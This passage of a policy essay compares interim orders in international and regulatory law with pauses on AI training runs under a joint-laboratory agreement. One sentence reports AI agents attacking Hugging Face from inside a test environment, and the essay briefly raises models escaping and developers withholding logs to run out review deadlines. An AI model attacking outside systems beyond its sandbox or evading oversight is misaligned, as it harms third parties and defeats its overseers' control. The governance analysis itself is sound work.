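The freeze seems to have had little immediate effect on the main project. In its *Ghana and Côte d'Ivoire Maritime Boundary Arbitration Update* (2015), Tullow Oil told investors that development was continuing on schedule, since the company had already drilled all ten wells it needed to start production. A partial freeze can therefore have almost no effect on a developer that has already finished the forbidden step. For example, a ban on new pretraining would not restrict a laboratory that had just finished pretraining.

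The final judgment placed all of Ghana's drilling on its own side of the new boundary. ITLOS's *Special Chamber Delivers Its Judgment on 23 September 2017* (2017) records a unanimous finding that Ghana had not violated the interim order. Côte d'Ivoire had complained about further drilling, but the judges held that Ghana's deepening of an existing well was not "new drilling", according to Bankes's *ITLOS Judgment in the Maritime Boundary Dispute between Ghana and Côte d'Ivoire*. A freeze on "new training" would raise the same question about whether more reinforcement learning on an old checkpoint counts as new.

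The judges also weakened the own-risk principle. They held that a state does not violate its neighbour's rights by drilling in a disputed area before judgment, even if it later loses the area, as long as both had claimed it in good faith. Bankes points out that the judges did not need to decide this, and doubts that it fits their interim order. One of the judges, Paik, thought that Ghana's extensive drilling before the order had breached its duty not to jeopardise a boundary agreement. If the majority's view applied to AI, a developer that sincerely rejected a finding could train throughout the dispute and owe nothing for it, even if it lost.

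Kishenganga is the most useful of these cases for drafters. India was building a hydroelectric plant in Jammu and Kashmir that would divert water from a river flowing into Pakistani-administered territory. Pakistan took the dispute to arbitration under the Indus Waters Treaty of 1960, which has its own test for interim orders. The Permanent Court of Arbitration's *Order on Interim Measures* (2011) sets out three alternative grounds for such an order: protecting a party's interests, preventing the dispute from getting worse, or avoiding prejudice to the final solution. The arbitrators relied on the last ground and held that it required neither urgency nor irreparable harm. It was enough that continued work might restrict their choice of remedy, or make their ruling prohibitively slow or expensive to carry out.

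Pakistan argued that reversing the project would get harder in sudden steps. Its lawyers asked whether it was "as easy for this Court to say demolish" as to say pause. India replied that only the diversion of water could harm Pakistan, and promised not to begin it before 2015. India also accepted the own-risk principle and promised to report any significant step.

The arbitrators stopped the work that would be much harder to reverse and let the rest continue. India could not build permanent works on or above the riverbed that might prevent the river from returning to its natural course. It could continue with the tunnel and powerhouse. The Hindu's *Permanent works on Kishenganga dam stayed* (2011) reports that India could also build temporary dams and a bypass tunnel and excavate below the riverbed. Kluwer Arbitration Blog's *Kishenganga Arbitration and Viability of International Arbitration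 in Resolving State-to-State Disputes* (2015) notes that it could lay the dam's underground foundations as well. The two countries had to inspect the site together.

The treaty also sets a time limit on interim orders. The arbitrators can extend an order, but not if the party that requested it has delayed the ruling by withholding information. This reduces a rival's incentive to prolong a halt.

In February 2013 the arbitrators let India build the dam and divert the water, provided that it left a minimum flow in the river, which they later set at nine cubic metres per second. The permanent works had been on hold for almost 17 months, and with hindsight Pakistan had not needed that protection. But India could work on other parts of the plant during that time, so the hold did less harm than a full halt would have done.

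The *Land Reclamation* case of 2003 shows how a court can use an interim period to gather evidence. Malaysia objected that Singapore's reclamation of land from the sea was damaging the strait between them. ITLOS let the work continue but told both countries to appoint a group of independent experts to study its effects within a year. It also forbade Singapore to build in ways that might cause irreparable harm. Singapore had already promised not to put a permanent stone wall around the most disputed area until the study was complete.

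The experts finished in late 2004, and the two governments settled the following April based on the experts' recommendations. Singapore agreed to reshape the shoreline and compensate Malaysian fishermen. This is the only one of these cases in which the interim order clearly helped resolve the factual dispute. An AI panel could not wait a year, since most training runs would be over by then, but it could appoint a joint testing team within days.

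### How often states obey

States have a poor record of obeying interim orders, even when the orders are binding. Völkerrechtsblog's *The New Compliance Monitoring Powers of the International Court of Justice* (2026) puts substantive non-compliance with the ICJ's orders at around 50% of cases since 2001. *Provisional Measures at the Crossroads* gives a similar figure for the period since *LaGrand* and says that compliance is falling.

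These percentages cover at most a few dozen orders, many with several clauses, so they depend heavily on how a researcher counts partial compliance. The dataset in *State Compliance with Provisional Measures Orders of the ICJ* (Vosloo, 2024), published for a master's thesis, covers orders from May 1947 to the end of 2023 and should make it easier to test other ways of counting.

States comply with final judgments much more often than with interim orders. *Compliance with ICJ/PCIJ Decisions on Territorial, River, and Maritime Issues* counts 29 decisions by the ICJ and its predecessor on those subjects. States carried out 25 of them directly and another three after an appeal, and refused only one. The two sets of cases differ, because recent interim orders often concern wars, in which complying would mean giving up a military campaign. But part of the difference in compliance probably comes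 from timing. By the time of a final judgment, a state may already have obtained most of what it wanted, as France had in 1974.

The cases above suggest that states are more likely to obey narrow orders than broad ones. India, Ghana and Singapore all accepted orders that let most of their work continue, while France ignored an order to stop its tests. However, India and Ghana had agreed to let the tribunal hear the dispute, whereas France denied the ICJ's jurisdiction, as Russia did in 2022. There are too few cases to tell whether the narrowness of the order or the state's prior consent mattered more.

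Two ICJ orders from May 2025 fit the mixed record. On 1 May, the court ordered Venezuela not to hold elections for a region that Guyana controls and Venezuela claims. Venezuela elected a governor for the region on 25 May anyway, though it put no polling stations there. On 5 May, the court rejected Sudan's request for an order against the United Arab Emirates and removed the case from its list because it manifestly lacked jurisdiction. This came two months after Sudan filed the case, so a court can dispose of a hopeless claim fairly quickly.

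States are much more willing to obey an order to report than an order to stop. Völkerrechtsblog finds 100% compliance with orders to report to the ICJ on what a state has done. The public could not see these reports until the court changed its rules, effective 2 February 2026 (*The ICJ's New Rules on Provisional Measures Reports*, 2026). Frequent public reports would be easy to require in an AI agreement, but inspectors would still have to check their accuracy.

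An order that one state ignores can still affect what other states do. Alexianu gives the example of Dutch human rights groups suing to block exports of aircraft parts to Israel, who could cite the ICJ's January 2024 order in their appeal. Countries that supply a laboratory with chips could similarly treat the panel's order as grounds for suspending deliveries. A suspension would take time to affect a laboratory that already has the chips it needs, but it would put its next training run at risk.

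### Where the comparison with a training run breaks down

International courts are too slow to set the first interim rule for a training run. The table shows how long each tribunal took to decide on an interim order, and how much longer it took for a settlement or decision to end the main dispute.

| Case | Interim rule | Days from request to order | Months from order to result |
|---|---|---|---|
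| Nuclear Tests | Halt | 44 | 18 |
| Great Belt | Continuation | 67 | 13 |
| Southern Bluefin Tuna | Halt to extra fishing | 28 | 11 |
| Land Reclamation | Continuation with limits | 33 | 18 |
| Pulp Mills | Continuation | 70 | 45 |
| Kishenganga | Partial freeze | 109 | 17 |
| Ghana/Côte d'Ivoire | Partial freeze | 57 | 29 |

The median wait for an interim order was 57 days. If the joint laboratory kept training during that wait, it would finish any run shorter than about 142 days before the panel decided whether to pause it. *LaGrand* shows that judges can act within a day when a life is at stake, but an AI agreement should not depend on that speed. It needs a default that applies from the moment of the finding and that the panel can then adjust.

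Dams and drilling rigs are also much easier to check from outside than AI training. Pakistani engineers could visit the riverbed and see whether India had poured concrete on it, and a drilling rig is visible from the air. An order on AI training modelled on Kishenganga would need inspectors with access to the laboratory's computers as well as its buildings.

The ICJ let Uruguay continue building a pulp mill partly because the mill could not pollute the river until it opened. This reasoning would also apply to a threshold for helping customers make weapons, since customers cannot misuse a model before they have access to it. It does not apply to the joint laboratory's threshold for autonomous cyberattack, because a model can do harm before release, as OpenAI's agents did when they attacked Hugging Face from inside a test environment.

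In one respect, stopping a training run is easier to justify than stopping an oil project, because a saved checkpoint does not deteriorate the way idle drilling equipment can.

The own-risk principle is the hardest part to apply to AI training. It is supposed to make builders cautious because they may lose what they have spent. Yet Denmark, Uruguay and Ghana all built or drilled while their right to do so was in dispute, and none had to remove anything. A laboratory has even less to lose. A company building a mill spends money on concrete and machinery that it could have kept by waiting, but a laboratory that owns its chips has already paid for them. If it has no other use for them, another 90 days of training costs little more than the electricity. The panel could order the finished model deleted, but the staff would keep what they had learned.

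The agreement would have to put the developer at real risk, for instance through a daily charge if it loses the dispute. It should also bar the panel from treating money spent after the finding as a reason for leniency, or the developer could strengthen its case by spending more. Neither measure would help if the model had already escaped or its weights had leaked. The Kishenganga test is a better guide to those dangers than the own-risk principle, because applying it means checking, before the work continues, whether the panel could still enforce its ruling afterwards.

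## Records of automatic stays, waiting periods and treaty deadlines

In those cases, the judges chose an interim rule after the dispute had begun. Some laws and treaties fix the rule in advance, so the parties know before filing a challenge what it will stop. Firms and governments have used some of these rules thousands of times, and their behaviour is a good test of the prediction that a party with a weak case will stall whenever the interim rule makes stalling profitable.

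### The 30-month stay on generic drugs

Since 1984, American law has automatically paused the approval of some generic drugs during patent disputes. A company that wants to sell a copy of a patented drug can apply to the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) and argue that the patents listed for the drug are invalid or do not cover its version. It must notify the patent holder, which has 45 days to sue. If it does, the FDA cannot give final approval for 30 months unless a court rules for the generic company sooner. After 30 months, the FDA may approve the copy even if the lawsuit is still going on.

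The patent holder does not have to post a bond or show that it is likely to win. The only check on stalling is that the judge may lengthen or shorten the stay if either side does not reasonably cooperate in moving the case along.

*Generic Drug Entry Prior to Patent Expiration* (2002), a study by the Federal Trade Commission, the US competition agency, examined how companies used the stay. For 72% of the drugs it examined, the brand-name company had sued the first generic applicant. The generic company had won 73% of the cases that courts had decided, and in the cases it won, the law had held back a drug that infringed no valid patent.

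This does not prove that the brand-name companies sued in bad faith. Some cases settled, and 30% still had no first ruling in June 2002. A company with a one-in-four chance of protecting a best-selling drug would often sue even without a stay. A 27% success rate would also be high enough to justify the 90-day halt in the decision-theory example, where the break-even probability was 13%. But a 30-month halt at $10 million a day would cost about $9.1 billion, and if it prevented the same $6 billion loss, the break-even probability would be 60%.

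Repeated stays were the clearer abuse. A brand-name company could list a new patent after the generic company had applied, sue again, and get another 30-month stay. The FTC (2002) found eight drugs with additional stays. One was BuSpar, Bristol-Myers Squibb's anxiety drug. In November 2000, hours before the main patent expired, the company listed a new one and blocked generic versions that were ready to ship. The generics reached the market about four months later, after a judge ordered the company to withdraw the listing.

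The FTC recommended allowing only one stay per generic application, and its chairman, Timothy Muris, presented the findings to the Senate in the *Prepared Statement of The Federal Trade Commission* (2003). Congress adopted the limit that year. Since then, only patents listed before the generic company applies can trigger a stay, and a generic company that is sued can ask the court to remove an improper listing. The reform ended most stacking of stays, but the first stay is still automatic, so brand-name companies still have a reason to list doubtful patents early. In November 2023 the FTC disputed more than 100 listings.

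The study also looked at settlements, in which some brand-name companies paid generic rivals to stay off the market. Both companies can gain because patients and insurers, who are not party to the deal, keep paying the higher price. The 2003 law requires companies to file these agreements with the government, and the Supreme Court ruled in 2013 that they can violate competition law. A developer and a rival state could likewise settle a contested finding on terms that benefit them both but harm everyone else exposed to the model. The adjudicator should therefore have to approve any settlement.

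After the 30 months, a generic company can start selling before the lawsuit ends, but it takes a large risk. Teva and Sun did this with the stomach drug Protonix and agreed in 2013 to pay $2.15 billion for the sales they had taken from the patent holders. Denmark, Uruguay and Ghana also went ahead at their own risk, and it cost them far less. The own-risk principle works for drugs because a court can count lost sales and the generic company can usually pay for them.

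### The stay on government contracts

A company that loses a bid for a US government contract can protest to the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits the government for Congress. If the company files soon enough, usually within ten days of the award, the contracting agency must stop work on the contract while the protest is pending. GAO has 100 days to rule, but the halt has no expiry date, so it would continue if the ruling were late.

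The agency can override the stay if urgent and compelling circumstances will not permit waiting. Once it has awarded the contract, it can also override the stay if continuing is in the best interests of the United States. Because this second ground is much looser, GAO must ignore the cost and disruption of cancelling the contract when an agency has relied on it, so the agency cannot improve its position by spending quickly before GAO makes its recommendation.

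RAND (2018) studied protests of defence contracts between 2008 and 2016 at Congress's request. The number of protests roughly doubled over the period, but firms protested fewer than 0.3% of contracts, and RAND called protests "exceedingly uncommon" (quoted in Inside Government Contracts, 2018). About 40% of protests led to some relief for the protester, either because GAO ruled in its favour or because the agency voluntarily corrected a mistake.

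The figures for all agencies are similar. Firms filed 1,688 cases in fiscal year 2025, down from 2,025 two years earlier, according to Bradley's *Inside GAO's 2025 Bid Protest Report* (2025), and 52% of protests led to some relief. GAO upheld only 14% of the protests it decided on the merits, according to Pillsbury's *Government Accountability Office Publishes Fiscal Year 2025 Bid Protest Statistics*, so most of the relief came from agencies that granted it before GAO ruled. Some of these agencies had found real errors, but others may have decided that redoing part of the competition was easier than leaving a contract idle for 100 days. The 52% therefore probably overstates how many protests had merit.

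Few losing bidders use their free halt, though patent holders often use theirs. A losing bidder usually earns nothing while the winner waits, and it may want to stay on good terms with the agency. An incumbent supplier is the exception because it may get an extension of its old contract during the stay. Defence officials told RAND that firms made too many weak allegations, and Congress has since acted on such complaints. The defence act for 2026 includes financial penalties for some unsuccessful protesters, according to Washington Technology's *Bid protest system working as intended, GAO data shows* (2025). Three lawyers at Covington & Burling wrote the article, and they see no wave of frivolous protests in the data. Law firms earn fees from protests, but the falling number of cases supports the lawyers' view.

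Crowell & Moring's *2025 GAO Bid Protest Annual Report* mentions anecdotal reports that more firms are going first to the Court of Federal Claims. That court has no automatic stay, though agencies often agree to wait. If firms protested mainly to stop work, they would be unlikely to make this switch.

GAO also rarely misses its deadline. It resolved 70% of defence protests within 60 days, according to Crowell & Moring's *RAND Corp. tells Congress that Bid Protests are Not a Problem* (2018), but RAND advised against shortening the 100-day limit because complex cases often need all of it. In November 2026 GAO reported that it had met the deadline in every case that year, and that agencies had fully implemented all its recommendations. GAO faces no automatic consequence for being late, but it must report every late decision to Congress, which funds it. So a deadline can work without an automatic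 consequence if the adjudicator answers to someone who cares whether the deadline is met.

A government shutdown stopped GAO from handling protests from 1 October to 12 November 2025, with 249 cases open, and GAO extended deadlines by up to 43 days. A similar closure at the Department of Commerce could use up nearly all of the FRONTIER Act's 45-day provisional order before anyone held a hearing. An agreement should specify whether its deadlines keep running while the adjudicator cannot work.

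### Clinical trials that start unless a regulator objects

Before testing a new drug on people in the United States, a company must send the FDA its laboratory and animal results, its manufacturing data and a plan for the trial. The trial may begin 30 days after the FDA receives the application unless the agency imposes a clinical hold. Grounds for a hold include an unreasonable and significant risk to participants and too little information to judge that risk.

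Once the FDA places a trial on hold, the default changes, and the trial cannot start without the FDA's permission. The FDA is supposed to answer the company's response to its objections within 30 days, but a late answer does not allow the trial to start. The FDA can also impose a hold on a trial that is already running, and a partial hold may stop only one dose or one group of patients.

Lapteva and Pariser (2016) examined about 1,400 applications that the FDA received in one year and found that the agency put about 9% on hold. The FDA tries to settle problems with the company before imposing a hold, unless participants are in immediate danger, so this figure leaves out trials that companies changed after a telephone call. Companies also often meet the FDA before they apply, so much of the review happens before the 30-day waiting period begins or in conversations during it.

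This arrangement puts pressure on both sides at different times. The FDA must review the application within a month, and it can impose a hold with no end date if the company leaves out important data. A similar rule for the joint laboratory might let a planned stage of training begin if the panel doesn't respond within 30 days, but require the panel's permission to resume after a hold.

A drug trial is also a better comparison for AI than a patent or a contract because the dispute is about danger and the developer has most of the evidence. But doctors can stop giving the drug, and a first trial usually involves a few dozen volunteers who have agreed to the risk. Nobody outside the joint laboratory has agreed to the risk of an autonomous cyberattack.

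### European mergers and the stopped clock

Large companies that want to merge in the European Union must notify the European Commission and wait. The first review takes 25 working days, or 35 if the companies offer concessions. If the Commission has serious doubts, it opens a second review of 90 working days, extendable to 125. If the Commission misses either deadline, the merger counts as approved.

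Of more than 9,000 mergers notified to the European Commission since 1990, it has blocked just over 30 and approved the great majority in the first review. The threat of automatic approval if they miss a deadline makes officials act on time, but it also makes them careful about when the review period starts and stops. In complex cases, companies usually discuss drafts with the Commission for months before formally notifying the merger, partly because officials can reject an incomplete notification.

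The Commission can also suspend the deadline for a review when a company fails to provide information it has requested. It opened its second review of Hyundai's proposed takeover of the shipbuilder Daewoo in December 2019 and blocked the deal in January 2022. The review had a nominal limit of about six months but took almost 25 months because the Commission suspended it three times.

Stopping the clock is reasonable here because the deadline benefits the companies that hold the information, and they cannot complete the merger while they wait. They want a quick answer but will often accept a suspension to avoid a refusal, so neither side has much reason to insist on the published deadline. An AI agreement could have the same problem if a developer under a light freeze and an overworked panel both found it convenient to wait. Capping the total length of suspensions would help, but a developer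 with damaging logs could withhold them until the cap ran out. Evidence still missing at that point should therefore count against whoever withheld it.

The companies do not always wait. Illumina, a maker of gene-sequencing machines, bought the cancer-testing company Grail in 2021 while the Commission was still reviewing the deal. The Commission fined it €432 million in 2023. A year later, the EU's highest court ruled that the Commission never had jurisdiction over the deal, and the Commission withdrew the fine. As with the tuna quotas, a dispute about jurisdiction undid an interim rule after it had been in force for some time.

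### World Trade Organization appeals with nobody to hear them

At the World Trade Organization (WTO), by contrast, a member's tariff or subsidy stays in force while a panel hears another member's challenge to it. The WTO's 166 members account for 98% of world trade, according to the Congressional Research Service's *World Trade Organization* (2026). Members then adopt the panel's report unless they all agree to reject it, but an appeal postpones adoption until the Appellate Body has ruled. Under WTO rules, the appeal should take no more than 90 days.

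The WTO's Appellate Body needs three members to hear an appeal. The United States has blocked appointments since 2017, and on 11 December 2019 membership fell below three. A government that loses before a panel can therefore "appeal into the void", as trade lawyers call it, and keep its measure for as long as the Appellate Body remains empty.

By early 2022, losing parties had appealed all but two of the panel reports issued since the Appellate Body stopped working. About 30 disputes were stuck on appeal by the end of 2024, and the number has grown since. The WTO's *Brazil requests dispute panel regarding additional duties imposed by the United States* (2026) records that on 24 November 2026 Colombia, on behalf of 132 members, proposed for the 102nd time to start filling the vacancies. The United States again refused. It argues that the Appellate Body exceeded its authority by creating new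 rights and obligations, and lists 56 examples from 2000 to 2019.

A recent dispute between China and the United States shows how little the strength of a party's case matters under this rule. China complained in March 2024 about tax credits in the Inflation Reduction Act that gave clean-energy projects a bonus for using American steel, iron and components. The United States did not dispute that the bonuses broke WTO rules. Its only defence was an exception for measures that protect public morals, which the panel rejected in January 2026, partly because American officials had always described the credits in economic terms. The United States appealed less than a month later. Naidu (2026) argues in *Into the Void* that when a government can keep a measure indefinitely by appealing, the quality of its legal defence becomes secondary. Naidu works for the South Centre, an organisation of developing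 countries, and wants those countries to have more room for their own subsidies, but the sequence of events supports the argument.

In 2020, a group of governments that includes the EU and China gave up the option to stall by setting up a substitute system in which arbitrators hear members' appeals. The arbitrators' first decision resolved a dispute between the EU and Colombia over frozen fries. In other cases, the members settled or accepted the panel's report. Pahis (2024), in *Appeals After the Appellate Body*, warns that there are too few cases for firm conclusions. The governments that join are also probably the ones most willing to comply anyway.

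Countries outside the system can still avoid a final ruling. In February 2026 the EU (2026) complained that Indonesia had turned down repeated offers of arbitration and then appealed a ruling on raw materials when no appeal body was available to hear the case. In the same statement, the EU rejected a panel's findings in another dispute with Indonesia and said it would elaborate "when an appeal instance becomes available".

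*2025 Had the Most WTO Complaints Since 2019* (2026) reports more new cases in 2025 than in any other year since the Appellate Body stopped working. A complaint can still put political pressure on a government or give it a reason to negotiate. China and Türkiye, for example, have repeatedly asked for more time to talk before WTO members consider a July 2026 report on Turkish measures against Chinese electric vehicles.

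At the WTO, one government disabled the dispute procedure by refusing to appoint judges, whereas the theory of delay assumed that a party stalls within a working procedure. The joint laboratory would be vulnerable to the same tactic if each member state had to approve the panel's experts. Its agreement should appoint substitutes in advance and make the panel's rulings binding during an appeal. In October 2026, WTO members discussed the stronger remedy of making panel reports final.

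### The Iran deal's snapback

As part of the 2015 nuclear agreement between Iran and six powers (the United States, Britain, France, Germany, Russia and China), the UN Security Council agreed to lift its sanctions if Iran limited its nuclear programme. Russia or China could veto new sanctions if Iran broke the agreement, so the negotiators included a way to restore the old sanctions that no veto could block, which diplomats called the snapback. Any state in the agreement could notify the Council of significant non-performance. The old sanctions would then return after 30 days unless the Council adopted a resolution to keep them lifted, and any permanent member could veto that resolution.

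The first attempt to use the snapback failed. The United States invoked it in August 2020, two years after leaving the agreement. Thirteen of the Council's 15 members thought the United States no longer had the right to do so, and the Council took no action.

Britain, France and Germany moved to restore UN sanctions on Iran on 28 August 2025, 51 days before their power to do so was due to expire. They said Iran had far more enriched uranium than the agreement allowed, and offered to extend the deadline by up to six months if Iran let inspectors back in, accounted for the uranium and resumed talks with the United States. On 9 September Iran agreed on inspection arrangements with the UN's nuclear agency, but the three governments did not think they were enough. On 19 September a resolution to keep the sanctions lifted failed, with four votes in favour, nine against and two abstentions. A Russian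 and Chinese proposal for a six-month extension failed by the same margin a week later, and the sanctions returned at the end of 27 September, New York time.

The snapback procedure worked as its designers intended, since the deadline took effect even though two permanent members opposed it. The deadline also led Iran to make a late concession on inspections, as the theory of deadlines would predict, but Iran abandoned the arrangement in November.

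Russia and China denied that the sanctions had returned. They argued that the three European governments had broken the agreement themselves and had not completed its dispute procedure, so their notice was invalid. The EU restored its own sanctions within days. States therefore disagreed about which law was in force as well as whether Iran had complied. An automatic halt on AI training could fail in the same way if the agreement does not say clearly who may file a finding and what steps must come first, because a state that dislikes the halt could argue that it never began.

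Under the reversed veto in the draft by Scher and colleagues, neither the United States nor China could lift a pause on its own developer. But unlike Iran, which had no vote on the Security Council, each country would be both a judge and a possible target, and either could keep the other's training run paused indefinitely. Giving each pause a fixed end and requiring a new finding to renew it, as in the FRONTIER Act, would reduce that risk for both countries.

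### Challenge inspections

The Chemical Weapons Convention, in force since 1997, has the strictest of these rules. Any member can demand an inspection of any site in another member's territory, and the accused state has no right to refuse. The inspection goes ahead unless three quarters of the Executive Council vote within 12 hours to stop it as frivolous, abusive or outside the convention's scope. The Council has 41 members, so 31 would have to vote to stop it. Neither the accuser nor the accused may vote.

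The accused state has up to 108 hours after the inspectors arrive in the country to let them into the site, and it can cover equipment or papers unrelated to chemical weapons. Negotiators were clearly worried that a rival could use an inspection to spy on a factory.

No member of the Chemical Weapons Convention has requested a challenge inspection in almost 30 years, although members have accused each other of serious violations. When Britain accused Russia of using a nerve agent in the English city of Salisbury in 2018, it asked the convention's inspectors to confirm what the poison was, on British soil, and did not demand an inspection in Russia. One reason for caution is that an inspection that finds nothing would embarrass the accuser and appear to clear the accused. The accused could also retaliate by demanding an inspection of its own. Some scholars think the possibility of an inspection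 deters cheating, but there is little evidence either way because nobody has requested one.

### Why parties use some rules constantly and others never

| Regime | Interim rule | Deadline | If the deadline passes | Record |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Generic drugs | No final approval | 30 months | The FDA may approve | Suits over 72% of drugs in the FTC's study, 73% of rulings for the generic company |
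| Government contracts | Work stops | 100 days for GAO's ruling | The halt continues | Fewer than 0.3% of defence contracts protested |
| Clinical trials | No trial | 30 days | The trial may start | About 9% put on hold |
| EU mergers | No merger | 25 to 125 working days, plus suspensions | The merger counts as approved | Little more than 30 blocked since 1990 |
| WTO appeals | The measure continues | 90 days on paper, none in practice | The measure continues | About 30 disputes stuck by the end of 2024 |
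| Iran snapback | Sanctions stay lifted | 30 days | Sanctions return | Invoked in 2020 and 2025, disputed both times |
| Challenge inspections | Preparations go ahead | 12 hours to object | The inspection goes ahead | Never requested |

The number of challenges depends mostly on how much the challenger gains while it waits. Patent holders keep selling at a high price during a stay, and they sue over most drugs. An ordinary losing bidder gains little from the wait and rarely protests. A state that requests a challenge inspection gains nothing until the inspectors find something. This pattern fits the theory of delay well and also holds for defenders. Governments at the WTO lose almost nothing by appealing and keep the measures they were defending.

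In the joint laboratory, a member state with its own AI programme is in much the same position as a patent holder, while an evaluator with no competing programme is more like a state considering an inspection. The chemical weapons record suggests that people with honest doubts staying silent is at least as likely as someone making a baseless finding. One remedy is to make tests routine, as chemical weapons inspectors have done with thousands of scheduled inspections that involve no accusation. If every checkpoint above a certain size had to pass a fixed test, a finding could follow from the score, and no individual or government would have to start the dispute.

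The rules that work best also have triggers that are hard to dispute, such as the date of a lawsuit or the receipt of an application. The snapback's trigger, "significant non-performance", was vaguer, and there were doubts about who could invoke the snapback. A capability threshold is probably closer to that kind of trigger, so an exact filing procedure is even more important.

The time limits carry over much less well. A drug patent lasts 20 years, so a 30-month stay takes up an eighth of its term. If models' time horizons kept doubling every 3.5 months, the rate METR found for 2024 and 2025, they would grow about 380-fold in 30 months and almost double in GAO's 100 days. Only the GAO limit is short enough to be plausible for a training dispute, and GAO meets it with settled rules, a permanent staff and experience from well over a thousand cases a year, all of which an AI panel might lack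 when it gets its first case.

GAO's recommendations also go to agencies that belong to the same government and depend on Congress for money. In the WTO and snapback records, where the losing side was a powerful state, governments ignored the result or denied that it was valid. A laboratory run jointly by several states would face the same problem. If its chips were all in one country, that country could continue the training run whatever the panel decided, so the other members would need some control over the hardware before the first dispute.
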